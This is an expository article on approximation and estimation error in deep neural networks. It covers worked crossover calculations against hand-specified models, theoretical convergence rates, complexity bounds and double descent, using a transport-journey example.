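# Approximation error and estimation error in deep neural networks: how much data a flexible model needs

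## The two errors and why sample size shifts their balance

Approximation error and estimation error are two parts of a predictive model's error on cases outside its training data. Approximation error comes from the form of the model. For example, a straight line cannot follow a curve, no matter how many data points we fit it to. Estimation error comes from the finite sample, which only roughly indicates which line or curve to choose.

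Deep neural networks pass their inputs through successive layers of simple units with adjustable weights. Their capacity, the range of functions they can express, is very large. The usual alternative is a hand-specified model, in which an expert chooses the functional form in advance and leaves only a few parameters to fit. The network typically has lower approximation error and higher estimation error. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows but approximation error does not, so a hand-specified model can predict better than a network when both are trained on a thousand cases, and worse when both are trained on a million.

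### Splitting the excess error

Suppose a transport agency has records of n past car journeys and wants to use a journey's distance and departure hour to predict how long it will take. An analyst first picks a family of candidate functions, such as all straight-line functions of distance or all functions that a network of a certain size can compute. A loss function measures the error of each prediction, for example as the squared difference between predicted and actual minutes. Training means searching the family for the function with the lowest average loss on the n records, a method called empirical risk minimisation.

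The agency cares about future journeys, though, and nobody can compute the average loss over those. The average over the sample stands in for it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, keeps the two quantities apart as empirical risk and population risk. Write R for the population version, the expected loss on a new case, and consider R for three different functions:

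- b, the best possible predictor from the given inputs. Under squared loss this is the conditional mean, here the average duration of all journeys with the same distance and hour.
- g, the best function in the chosen family, which the analyst would pick with unlimited data.
- f, the function in the family that has the lowest average loss on the n records.

The excess error of the trained model is R(f) − R(b). Adding and subtracting R(g) splits it in two:

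R(f) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(f) − R(g)]

The bracket with g and b is the approximation error, and the bracket with f and g is the estimation error. Neither can be negative, because b is at least as good as any function and g is at least as good as any function in the family, including f. The approximation error doesn't depend on the sample, so more data cannot reduce it. The estimation error depends on which n journeys the agency recorded, so theorists usually average it over all possible samples.

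Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace this decomposition to the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s. They also explain why the two errors trade off. Enlarging the family cannot make its best member worse, so approximation error falls or stays the same. But a larger family also contains more functions that fit the particular sample well by chance, and a small dataset is not enough to distinguish these from the good ones. Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses on one dataset.

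The remaining term, R(b), is the irreducible error. Two journeys of the same length at the same hour take different times, and no function of distance and hour can predict the difference. The total expected error is the sum of the irreducible error, the approximation error and the estimation error.

### Training that stops early

The derivation assumes that training actually finds f. For a deep network it rarely does, because the search proceeds in small steps over a complicated surface and somebody has to stop it at some point. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a term to cover this. If training returns a function h whose average loss on the sample lies within some tolerance of the minimum, the excess error becomes

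R(h) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(h) − R(f)]

and the new bracket is the optimisation error. A tighter tolerance generally reduces it, at the price of computing time.

Bottou and Bousquet used the extra term to distinguish two situations. When data is the limit, the analyst can run the optimiser until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves only the trade-off between approximation and estimation. When computing time is the limit, a rough fit to many examples may give lower error than a careful fit to few. In their analysis of models that are linear in their parameters, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on one random example at a time, was among the best methods for reaching low error on new cases in a fixed time, even though it was among the worst for minimising the sample loss.

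Most comparisons between networks and expert-built models are data-limited, but optimisation error still affects them. When a researcher trains a network on simulated data and measures its distance from the truth, the result combines estimation and optimisation error. The optimisation error can even be negative, because f minimises loss on the sample rather than the population, and a search that stops early may end on a function with lower population loss than f. Practitioners use this deliberately. Early stopping is a common form of regularisation, the general name for penalties and training practices that favour simpler fits.

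### Where omitted variables belong

Rain lengthens journeys, but the agency does not record it. Whether the resulting error should be attributed to the model family or counted as irreducible depends on the benchmark used.

Suppose that journey time has a variance of 1, in suitable units, once distance, hour and rain are known, and that rain adds another 0.5 that distance and hour cannot explain. The best possible predictor using only distance and hour then has an error of 1.5. Because b is defined above relative to the available inputs, all of this error is irreducible. If the agency starts recording rain, the irreducible error drops to 1.

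Other authors measure approximation error relative to the full process that generated the data. In *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated people choosing between two options and withheld some of the variables from the models, 5 out of 20 in one version and 20 out of 50 in another. The network's error levelled off above the theoretical minimum, and they counted the remaining gap as approximation error. By that convention, the 0.5 due to rain would also be approximation error.

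Total error is the same under either convention. Neither a bigger network nor more records with the same columns would remove the "approximation error" reported in a study of this kind, though the term could lead a reader to think a bigger network would. The claim that networks can approximate any function covers only functions of the variables they receive, as Wang and colleagues point out. Those variables may still supply some of the missing information. If it rains mostly in the mornings, the hour of departure carries part of the effect of rain, and a flexible model can learn that part.

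### Bias and variance are a different pair

Many textbooks describe the same trade-off in terms of bias and variance, which resemble approximation error and estimation error but are different quantities. Some textbooks treat the two pairs of terms as interchangeable. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) write that statisticians also call estimation error the variance and approximation error the bias.

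Bias and variance describe a learning procedure across all the samples it might receive. If a thousand agencies each trained the same kind of model in the same way on their own n journeys, one could average their predictions for any distance and hour. Under squared loss, the bias is the squared gap between that average prediction and the best possible one, and the variance is the spread of the individual predictions around the average. Both are then averaged over distances and hours. Approximation error compares the best function in the family with the best function there is, so it involves no training.

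Bias and approximation error can differ. If the truth is linear, a linear model has zero approximation error, but a training rule that penalises large coefficients shrinks the fitted coefficients towards zero and so introduces bias. Brown and Ali show that bias can also be smaller than approximation error. Their example is a regression stump, which predicts one value below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has two steps, so it is no longer a stump and may fit the truth better than any stump could. When they grew regression trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero after a depth of six while the approximation error was still positive, which makes bias a poor measure of a model's capacity.

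Brown and Ali's theorem states exactly how the two pairs are related for squared loss and a wider class of losses. Bias equals the approximation error plus part of the estimation error, specifically the difference in error between the average prediction and g. Variance equals the rest of the estimation error plus the optimisation error. If the fitted coefficients, averaged over samples, equal the best coefficients in the family, the two pairs have the same values. Brown and Ali give ordinary least squares as an example. The split into approximation and estimation error also applies to any loss, including the number of wrong classifications, for which the usual bias–variance formula does not hold. This makes the split more convenient for comparing a network with another kind of model.

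### A worked crossover

For linear least squares with fixed inputs, the estimation error at those inputs is at most σ²d/n, where d is the number of parameters, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) notes this standard bound. When the noise variance is 1, each parameter adds 1/n to the bound.

The agency could model its journeys in two ways, with squared error as the loss and noise variance 1. The hand-specified model has 20 parameters and a slightly wrong form, which gives it an approximation error of 0.04 at any sample size, so its excess error is 0.04 + 20/n. The flexible model can represent the true function exactly but has the estimation error of a model with 2,000 parameters, so its excess error is 2,000/n.

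| Sample size n | Excess error, hand-specified model | Excess error, flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0600 | 2.0000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0420 | 0.2000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0402 | 0.0200 |

At 10,000 journeys, the flexible model has nearly five times the excess error of the hand-specified model, but at 100,000 it has only half as much. The tenfold increase in data reduces the flexible model's error by 0.18. It reduces the hand-specified model's error by less than 0.002, because that model had already learned nearly everything its form allows.

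The two are equal where 0.04 + 20/n = 2,000/n. Multiplying through by n gives 0.04n = 1,980, and so n = 49,500. This is the crossover sample size, the point at which the flexible model's error passes below that of the simpler rival. More generally, when the flexible family contains the truth, the crossover lies at

n = (noise variance × difference in number of parameters) ÷ approximation error of the simpler model

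A better hand-specified model therefore moves the crossover to a larger sample size. If an expert cuts the approximation error from 0.04 to 0.02, the crossover doubles to 99,000. An approximation error of 0.04 corresponds to predictions that are typically off by 0.2. Halving that distance to 0.1 would cut the squared error to 0.01 and move the crossover to 198,000. With no misspecification, the excess errors are 20/n for the hand-specified model and 2,000/n for the flexible one, so the curves never cross. The flexible model's excess error is a hundred times larger at every sample size, though both errors eventually become too small to matter. Doubling the noise variance also doubles the crossover, because noise increases the estimation errors but doesn't change the approximation error.

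These figures leave out the irreducible error of 1, which published comparisons normally include. With it included, the total errors at 100,000 journeys are about 1.04 and 1.02, so halving the excess error reduces the total by about two per cent.

The table's entry for 2,000 parameters and 1,000 observations is only notional, because infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit the sample equally well and the formula σ²d/n no longer applies. Deep networks routinely have more parameters than data points. Around the point where the two numbers are equal, the error can rise and then fall again, an effect called double descent.

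### Learning curves

A plot of either excess error in the example against n, with the irreducible error added back, is a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as the expected error of a learning procedure on new data, averaged over all training sets of size n, as a function of n. (Engineers often use the same phrase for a plot of error against training time, which is something else.)

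In 1997 Mørch, Hansen and colleagues, in *Nonlinear versus Linear Models in Functional Neuroimaging*, called the crossing of such curves "generalization crossover". They argued, much as above, that a simple model's constraints allow stable parameter estimates from few examples but also keep its error from falling much further. Viering and Loog collect later evidence. In one study of 36 datasets, the curves of logistic regression and decision trees crossed in 15, with the simpler logistic regression ahead on small samples. In another, which compared logistic regression with the still simpler naive Bayes, the curves crossed in 7 of 15 datasets. These counts may well be too low, since a dataset can be too small to show the crossing.

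The form "constant plus something over n" also has some theoretical support. Viering and Loog report a result of Amari and Murata for models trained by maximum likelihood, with loss measured in log probability. For large n, the expected loss exceeds a floor by an amount proportional to the number of parameters divided by n. If the model is misspecified, the floor is the loss of the best model in the family, and an effective number of parameters replaces the actual one.

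The 1/n rate is a simplification, and the crossover is sensitive to it. Bottou and Bousquet mention rates between 1/n and 1/√n. If the flexible model has the same excess error of 0.2 at 10,000 journeys but improves only as 1/√n after that, the crossover moves from 49,500 to about 249,000 journeys. No one could have told the two rates apart from the data at n = 10,000. Viering and Loog conclude from their survey that no single formula fits all learning curves.

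Not all learning curves follow the 1/n form, in which error never rises with more data and the gains diminish steadily. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested for these two properties in the learning curves of a range of standard methods on 265 classification datasets. About 14 per cent of the curves significantly violated at least one of them. The rate varied by method, from 1.5 per cent for decision trees and 5.3 per cent for logistic regression to 27.9 per cent for the multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network. Yan and colleagues also tested a common shortcut for choosing a model, which is to train all the candidates on a small sample, discard the worst and repeat with more data. Crossing curves made the shortcut less reliable, because a model that is behind on the small sample might have done best on the full dataset.

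## What theorems say about how much data a network needs

The worked example of the crossover assumed that the flexible model could represent the true function and that its estimation error was that of a model with 2,000 parameters. For a real network, nobody knows the approximation error or the estimation error in advance. Theorists have instead derived bounds on both from assumptions about the function the network has to learn.

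The best-known theorem about neural networks concerns only approximation error. A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of units, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function to its own weighted sum of the inputs. Around 1990 Cybenko, Hornik and others proved that such networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some network of this kind stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. Zhao gives a general version in which the units can use any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

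Zhao also describes a simple construction for one input. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 never has a slope steeper than 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. The construction divides the interval into ten steps and assigns each breakpoint a unit that switches from 0 to 1 when the input passes it. It then weights each unit by the change in the function since the previous breakpoint. The sum is a staircase that agrees with the function at every breakpoint and differs from it by at most 0.1 in between. With d inputs, the same construction needs a grid of 10^d cells, or 10^20 for 20 inputs.

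This theorem does not involve sample size. Its construction uses the function's exact values at chosen points, while an analyst has noisy observations at whatever points the sample contains. The theorem guarantees that a wide enough network has a tiny approximation error, but the estimation error at that width could be enormous.

### A bound for networks with one hidden layer

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked out how wide is wide enough for a particular class of functions. Write the function as a combination of waves, multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. The total, C, measures how much the function oscillates. If C is finite, a network with m hidden units can achieve a squared approximation error of order C²/m. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. (From here on, d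 counts inputs, not parameters as in the least-squares formula.)

The proof relies on random sampling. A function with finite C is an average over infinitely many units. If one draws m units at random from the right distribution, their average approximates the function with a squared error that falls as 1/m in any number of dimensions.

Barron compared this with methods that fix their functions in advance, such as polynomials or sine waves, and fit only the coefficients. No set of m fixed functions can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than (1/m)^(2/d) for the same class. With 20 inputs the exponent is 0.1, so a tenfold cut in approximation error takes ten billion times as many fixed functions but only ten times as many network units. This is because exponentially many different waves share the same frequency, and a fixed set has to include all of them, whereas a network can tune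 its units to the ones in the target.

A year later Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the estimation error. For a network with m units fitted to n observations, the expected excess error is at most of order

C²/m + (m·d/n)·log n

The first term is the approximation error, which falls with width. The second is the estimation error, which rises with width, because the network has about m·d weights and each costs about 1/n, much as in least squares, times a logarithm. To find the best width, differentiate with respect to m and set the result to zero:

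−C²/m² + (d·log n)/n = 0, and so m = C·√(n/(d·log n))

At this width the two terms are equal, and the bound becomes 2C·√((d·log n)/n). Ignoring the logarithm, excess error falls as 1/√n for any number of inputs. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error tenfold takes somewhat more than a hundred times as much data.

Suppose that d is 20, C is 5 and the unknown constants are all 1. The best width is then 37 units at 10,000 observations and about 300 at a million, and the bound falls from 1.36 to 0.17. More data does not reduce the approximation error of a given network, but it lets the analyst use a wider one without too much estimation error. The formula for the best width contains C, which the analyst does not know, but Barron proved that choosing the width from the data, with a penalty for complexity, achieves the same rate.

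The error bound depends heavily on C, which Barron notes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. It does so for many functions that depend only on the distance from a centre and for many products of one-input functions. In those cases, the dimension still affects the bound through C, even though it does not appear in the exponent. For other functions, C grows no faster than d.

### The curse of dimensionality and how structure avoids it

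Classical statistics makes the weaker assumption that the function is smooth. A function is β-smooth if, roughly, it has β bounded derivatives. For such functions, the best achievable excess error under squared loss is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). This is a minimax rate, meaning that no method can do better on the hardest functions in the class.

The exponent comes from balancing the two errors. Suppose we divide the input space into cells of side s and fit a separate polynomial in each cell. The squared approximation error is of order s^(2β). There are s^(−d) cells, so the number of parameters is proportional to s^(−d) and the estimation error is of order s^(−d)/n. Setting the two equal gives s = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and both errors are then of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

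For β = 2 and 20 inputs, the exponent is 4/24, or one sixth, so cutting the error tenfold takes a million times as much data. This is the curse of dimensionality, and it affects networks as much as any other method if smoothness is the only assumption.

This rate makes the finite-C result less surprising. Barron shows that a function of 20 inputs has a finite C if its derivatives up to order 12 are square-integrable. For functions that smooth, the classical exponent is 24/44, slightly better than one half. Networks therefore have a better rate only on functions that have a finite C but are less smooth.

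Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, used a different assumption, which suits deep networks better. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The assumption is that the true function works in stages, each made up of functions of only a few variables. For example, journey time might depend on 20 inputs, with length and speed limit giving the time for one stretch of road, traffic and weather giving a delay, and later stages combining these results two at a time.

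If the functions at stage i have smoothness β_i and take at most t_i variables, a suitable deep network has an excess error of order

the largest, over all stages, of n^(−2β*_i/(2β*_i + t_i))

up to logarithmic factors. The effective smoothness β*_i equals β_i if all later stages have smoothness of at least 1. Each rougher stage that follows multiplies it by that stage's smoothness. The slowest stage sets the rate, and the total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent.

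When every piece is a function of two variables and has β = 2, the exponent is 4/6, and a tenfold cut in error requires about 32 (10^1.5) times as much data. If the final stage is instead a function of one variable with smoothness 1/2, the same cut requires 100 times as much data. The table compares several assumptions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about a function of 20 inputs | Excess error falls as | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
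|---|---|---|
| Smooth with β = 2, no other structure | n^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as much |
| Finite C | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Built from two-input pieces with β = 2 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| Sum of one-input functions with β = 2 | n^(−4/5) | 18 times |
| Known form with a fixed number of parameters | n^(−1) | 10 times |

Schmidt-Hieber also proved a lower bound showing that no method can improve on the compositional rate by more than logarithmic factors, as long as later stages don't involve more variables than earlier ones supply. Bauer and Kohler, in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, proved that networks can avoid the curse when the function has suitable structure. Nobody has to specify which variables go together. But the theorems assume this structure and don't show that journey times, purchases or diagnoses have it. Schmidt-Hieber calls it conceivable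 for many of the problems on which networks do well.

The theorem also requires a sparse network, in which most of the weights are zero. For two-input pieces with β = 2, the number of non-zero weights should be of order n^(1/3)·log n. If the constant were 1, that would be about 530 non-zero weights for 100,000 observations. An ordinary fully connected network has far more weights, and all of them are non-zero.

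Another kind of structure is that a function may hardly change in some directions. A small shift of a photograph, for example, should not change a classifier's output. Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, let the smoothness β differ by direction. If S is the sum of 1/β over all directions, deep networks achieve the rate n^(−2/(2+S)), again up to logarithms. With 20 directions that all have β = 2, S is 10 and the exponent is one sixth, so cutting the error tenfold takes a million times as much data. If 18 of the directions have β = 36 instead, S falls to 1.5 and the same cut takes about 56 times as much. Other theorists had obtained fast rates by assuming that the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. A little noise in the inputs breaks that assumption, but the function can still be smoother in some directions than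 in others.

### Networks against kernels and other linear estimators

A fast rate is a reason to prefer networks only if other methods cannot match it. Many standard methods are linear estimators. They predict with a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Examples include nearest-neighbour averaging and kernel ridge regression, which relies on a fixed measure of similarity between cases.

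Suzuki and Nitanda compared deep networks with all linear estimators on functions that vary along a single unknown direction in the input space and may be much rougher in some places than in others. The network's excess error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+1)), up to logarithms. No linear estimator can do better than about n^(−(2β+d)/(2β+2d)). With β = 2 and d = 20 inputs, the exponents are 0.80 and 0.55, so cutting the excess error tenfold takes 18 times as much data for the network and 68 times as much for the best linear estimator. As the number of inputs grows, the factor for the best linear estimator approaches 100, while the network's stays at 18.

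The network has this advantage because its first layer can learn the relevant direction, while a kernel method has no layer that adapts. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (Hayakawa and Suzuki, 2019) explains this geometrically, using the fact that a linear estimator's worst error on a family of functions is no smaller than its worst error on averages of those functions. An average of many functions that each vary along a different direction varies along all of those directions, so a linear estimator benefits little when the true function varies along only one.

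The gap can be much wider for particular methods. Schmidt-Hieber showed that estimators built from wavelets (small localised waves) suffer the full curse of dimensionality on smooth functions of the sum of the inputs. With 20 inputs and β = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^11 times as much data with wavelets and 32 times as much with a network. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, proved that networks also reach the optimal rate on functions that are smooth except for jumps, while linear estimators do not.

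The methods that networks outperform in these theorems do not include hand-specified models. An expert who knew that the outcome depended on the sum of the inputs could add them up and fit a curve in one variable, achieving the network's rate with far fewer parameters. The theorems show the value of discovering structure that nobody has specified, so the case they make for networks is strongest where expertise is weakest.

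### Networks as a first step in economic estimation

Economists often want a single number, such as the average effect of a road toll on car trips. When drivers who faced the toll differ from those who did not, economists commonly start by using each driver's characteristics to predict the chance of facing the toll and the number of trips with and without it. They then use a formula to combine these predictions into an estimate of the average effect.

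Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, proved error bounds for deep ReLU networks that hold at finite sample sizes and cover a range of regression-type losses. They then showed that networks used in the first step meet the conditions for valid inference in the second, so confidence intervals for the final number are correct in large samples.

This use of a network does not require the best possible rate. In double machine learning, the formula that combines the two first-step predictions makes their errors multiply. If each typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, which is of size n^(−1/2), and so becomes negligible. The squared error of each prediction must therefore shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The classical rate meets this condition only if 2β is greater than d, so a function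 of 20 inputs must have more than ten derivatives. Functions built from two-input pieces with β = 2 meet it easily. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) generalises these results from plain prediction to networks inside structured economic models. The guarantees on the final estimate are still for large samples, and an economist with 5,000 records cannot use them to determine whether that sample is large enough.

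### Counting weights and measuring their size

All the rates so far depend on assumptions about the true function. Other theorems bound the estimation error using only properties of the model family.

The older bounds use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in the plane in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, and linear classifiers with d inputs have VC dimension d + 1. The estimation error, measured as a share of wrong predictions, is at most of order √(VC dimension/n).

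A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. In a companion paper on travel choice, Wang and colleagues cite the VC dimension as an upper bound on a network's estimation error and describe a network with 25 inputs, seven hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs, which has about 64,000 weights. If we use that number as a stand-in for the VC dimension, the square root of the VC dimension divided by 10,000 observations is about 2.5. A bound of this size is uninformative because no classifier can be wrong more than 100 per cent of the time.

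Rademacher complexity leads to bounds of another kind. Toss a coin for each of the n observations to give it a random label of +1 or −1, and find the function in the family whose outputs correlate best with these meaningless labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average correlation over many rounds of tosses:

the expected value of the largest (1/n)·Σ e_i·f(x_i) over all f in the family

where e_i is the random label. A family that can follow noise closely has a high complexity. For losses that do not change too steeply with the prediction, the estimation error is at most a small multiple of this number.

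A linear model shows why the result can be so much smaller. Let f(x) = w·x, and suppose that the weight vector w has length at most B and every input vector has length at most R. The best w points in the same direction as the sum of the e_i·x_i, so the largest correlation is B/n times the length of that sum. Because the labels are independent, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the expected length is at most R·√n. The complexity is therefore at most

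B·R/√n

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. With a million weights, 10,000 observations, and B and R both equal to 1, the VC formula gives 10 and this one gives 0.01. The family contains a wide variety of functions, but their weights are so small that all of them are too flat to fit random labels.

Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to networks for travel choice, and conclude that the size of the weights matters more than their number in bounding the estimation error. They offer this as a partial explanation for why networks overfit less than their weight counts suggest. The argument works only if training keeps the weights small. Bounds for deep networks typically multiply the layers' norms, which measure the overall size of each layer's weights. If ten layers each have a norm of 2, they contribute a factor of 1,024, and bringing 1,024/√n below 0.1 takes about 100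 million observations. With norms of 1, the factor is 1 and the same bound takes only 100 observations.

### From rates to a crossover

The amount of data a network needs to match a hand-specified model depends on the constant in the network's error as well as the rate at which that error falls. Suppose the hand-specified model has an approximation error of 0.04, as in the journey example, and negligible estimation error. Suppose also that the network's excess error is A·n^(−2/3), the compositional rate for two-input pieces. The theorems establish only that some finite A exists. The two errors are equal at n = (A/0.04)^1.5, which is 125 observations if A is 1, about 4,000 if A is 10, and 125,000 if A is 100.

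The constants obtainable from the proofs are too large to be useful. Schmidt-Hieber builds the approximating network from smaller ones, and the limit on the number of non-zero weights for a two-input piece with β = 2 contains a factor of 141 × 5^5, or about 440,000. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to minimise the constants, and the true ones may be far smaller. Schmidt-Hieber also suggests that large constants could explain why deep learning beats other methods only on large samples. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, in *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*, add that the constants depend on unspecified constants in the conditions on the network's depth, width and sparsity.

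The full bound for the compositional rate also includes a factor of (log n)³. Starting from 10,000 observations, a tenfold cut in the bound takes about 270 times as much data with this factor, compared with 32 times without it. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the factor is an artefact of the proof.

Most of these results are upper bounds, so even with exact constants, the point where two bounds cross may be far from the point where the errors themselves cross. The matching lower bounds apply to the hardest functions in each class, and an actual problem may be much easier.

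These results also leave open whether training can find a good enough network. Suzuki and Nitanda assume that the analyst finds the best-fitting sparse network, which requires a combinatorial search that nobody carries out in practice. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem includes the optimisation error and shows that a network achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, only if training comes close to the best fit on the sample. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent does so. Barron showed in 1993 that adding units one at a time preserves the 1/m approximation rate, but knew of no algorithm that provably gives accurate estimates in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

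Theorists can prove that training succeeds for some very wide networks. As Zhao explains in the 2026 monograph, these proofs apply where the network's internal features change slowly, so they may not explain how networks learn features. But networks gained their advantage over kernel methods by learning features, such as the one direction that matters. This statistical advantage may therefore disappear in the setting where the training guarantees are strongest.

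Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, model learning as encountering features, some common and some rare. Each observation contains the feature of rank r with a probability proportional to r^(−u), and that feature contributes an error proportional to r^(−v) until the learner has seen it once. After n observations, the learner has seen most features up to a rank of about n^(1/u), and the error from the remaining features falls as n^(−(v−1)/u). The exponents u and v describe how often features occur and how much they matter, so one could try to measure them, unlike the smoothness of an unknown function.

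The model also gives the constant in front of the rate, so one can compute how many observations the flexible learner needs before its error falls below the hand-specified model's 0.04. If u and v are both 2 and the contribution of rank r is exactly r^(−2), the remaining error is about 1.14/√n, and the crossover comes at about 800 observations. If v is 1.5, so that the contributions shrink more slowly, as r^(−1.5), the remaining error is about 2.05·n^(−1/4) and the crossover comes at about 7 million. Both figures are optimistic for the flexible learner, because the model assumes independent observations and perfect learning from a single example. With noisy outcomes, a learner would have to see each feature many times. An analyst would also have to know v quite precisely to predict the crossover, since changing v from 2 to 1.5 raises it by a factor of nearly 9,000.

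## Networks with more parameters than data points

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem applies to sparse networks, but in practice people often use networks with many more weights than observations and train them until the training error is zero. According to the textbook trade-off, such an overparameterised network has almost no approximation error but a huge estimation error, so it should predict badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, cite a standard textbook's warning that a model that fits the training data perfectly shows a sign of overfitting and usually predicts poorly on new cases.

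Many of these networks still predict well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, discusses the best-known demonstration, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2016. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, could fit a training set perfectly even when its labels were random, so they had the capacity to overfit. With the correct labels, the same kind of network classified new images well. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the theory of generalisation needed rethinking, but Wilson disagrees.

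### Least squares when parameters and observations are nearly equal

Linear regression shows the same behaviour and is simple enough that its error can be calculated. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers an outcome that depends linearly on 1,000 independent inputs, each with variance 1. The vector of true coefficients has norm 1, and the noise variance σ² is 0.01. A linear model of all the inputs includes the true function, so its approximation error is zero and all of its excess error is estimation error.

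When a linear model has 1,000 coefficients and fewer than 1,000 observations, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the sample perfectly, and the training method determines which one the analyst gets. Gradient descent lowers the sample loss in small steps, and each step is a weighted sum of the observed input vectors. If it starts from zero, the coefficient vector is therefore always a weighted sum of those input vectors too. Only one perfect fit has this form, and it is the shortest coefficient vector that fits perfectly.

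For d parameters and n observations, when both are large, the excess error is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) when n is less than d

σ²·d/(n − d) when n is greater than d

The term 1 − n/d is the fraction of the true coefficient vector's squared length that lies in directions the sample does not cover. It shrinks as n grows. The other terms come from noise and grow without limit as n approaches d from either side.

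| Observations, with 1,000 parameters | Excess error, gradient descent | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 observations makes the excess error about five times as large. At 990, the model does no better than predicting zero every time.

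This happens because the 991st input vector lies almost entirely in directions that the first 990 already cover. Its squared length is about 1,000, and only about 10 of that comes from a new direction. To fit the new outcome exactly, including its noise, the coefficients have to change along this new component, and the shorter it is, the larger the change. With 100 observations, most of each new vector lies in new directions, so a small change is enough. With 2,000, the model can no longer fit every outcome exactly, and much of the noise averages out.

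If we instead keep the sample fixed and add parameters, the error can fall, rise to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of observations, and then fall again. This pattern is called double descent, and Wilson traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

The peak depends on the training rule. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the coefficient vector, so the model no longer has to fit every outcome exactly. With the best penalty, the excess error e solves

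e² + (n/d − 1 + σ²)·e = σ²

for large d, which gives the last column of the table. It falls at every step. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) is devoted to this remedy.

When n is far above the threshold, σ²d/(n − d) is close to the σ²d/n used for the journey models. If the journey inputs were like the ones here, the crossover between the 20-parameter and 2,000-parameter models would move only from 49,500 to about 51,500 journeys.

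### Experiments with larger and larger models

Belkin and colleagues looked for the same curve using 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Their model was a sum of N waves with random frequencies, which is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay fixed. When several sets of coefficients fitted the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As N grew, the test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising, and peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability. The error then fell below its earlier minimum and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many waves.

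The size of the coefficients also peaked at N = 10,000 and then fell. Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by arguing that a larger family contains more functions that fit the data perfectly, so the smallest of them can be smaller and smoother. When they fitted ten data points with random ReLU units, the norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000 units.

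Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. With ten classes, the network has to fit 40,000 numbers, and test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. By the same arithmetic, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller than that, and Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve described them better.

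In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested larger networks on photographs and translation. They varied the width of two kinds of image network and of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. At a width of 64, one image network had about 1.6 million weights, while its training set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 photographs. They often replaced 10 to 20 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones, which made the peaks in test error higher. Peaks also appeared without this added noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in translation. Under ordinary training on CIFAR-10 without added noise, one of the image networks had a test error that levelled off instead of peaking.

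Nakkiran and colleagues defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of samples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Test error peaked where this number was close to the actual sample size, so the number of weights alone did not determine where the peak fell. Wrong labels moved the peak towards larger networks because they are harder to fit. Training for longer raises the effective complexity, and some large networks went through double descent during a single training run.

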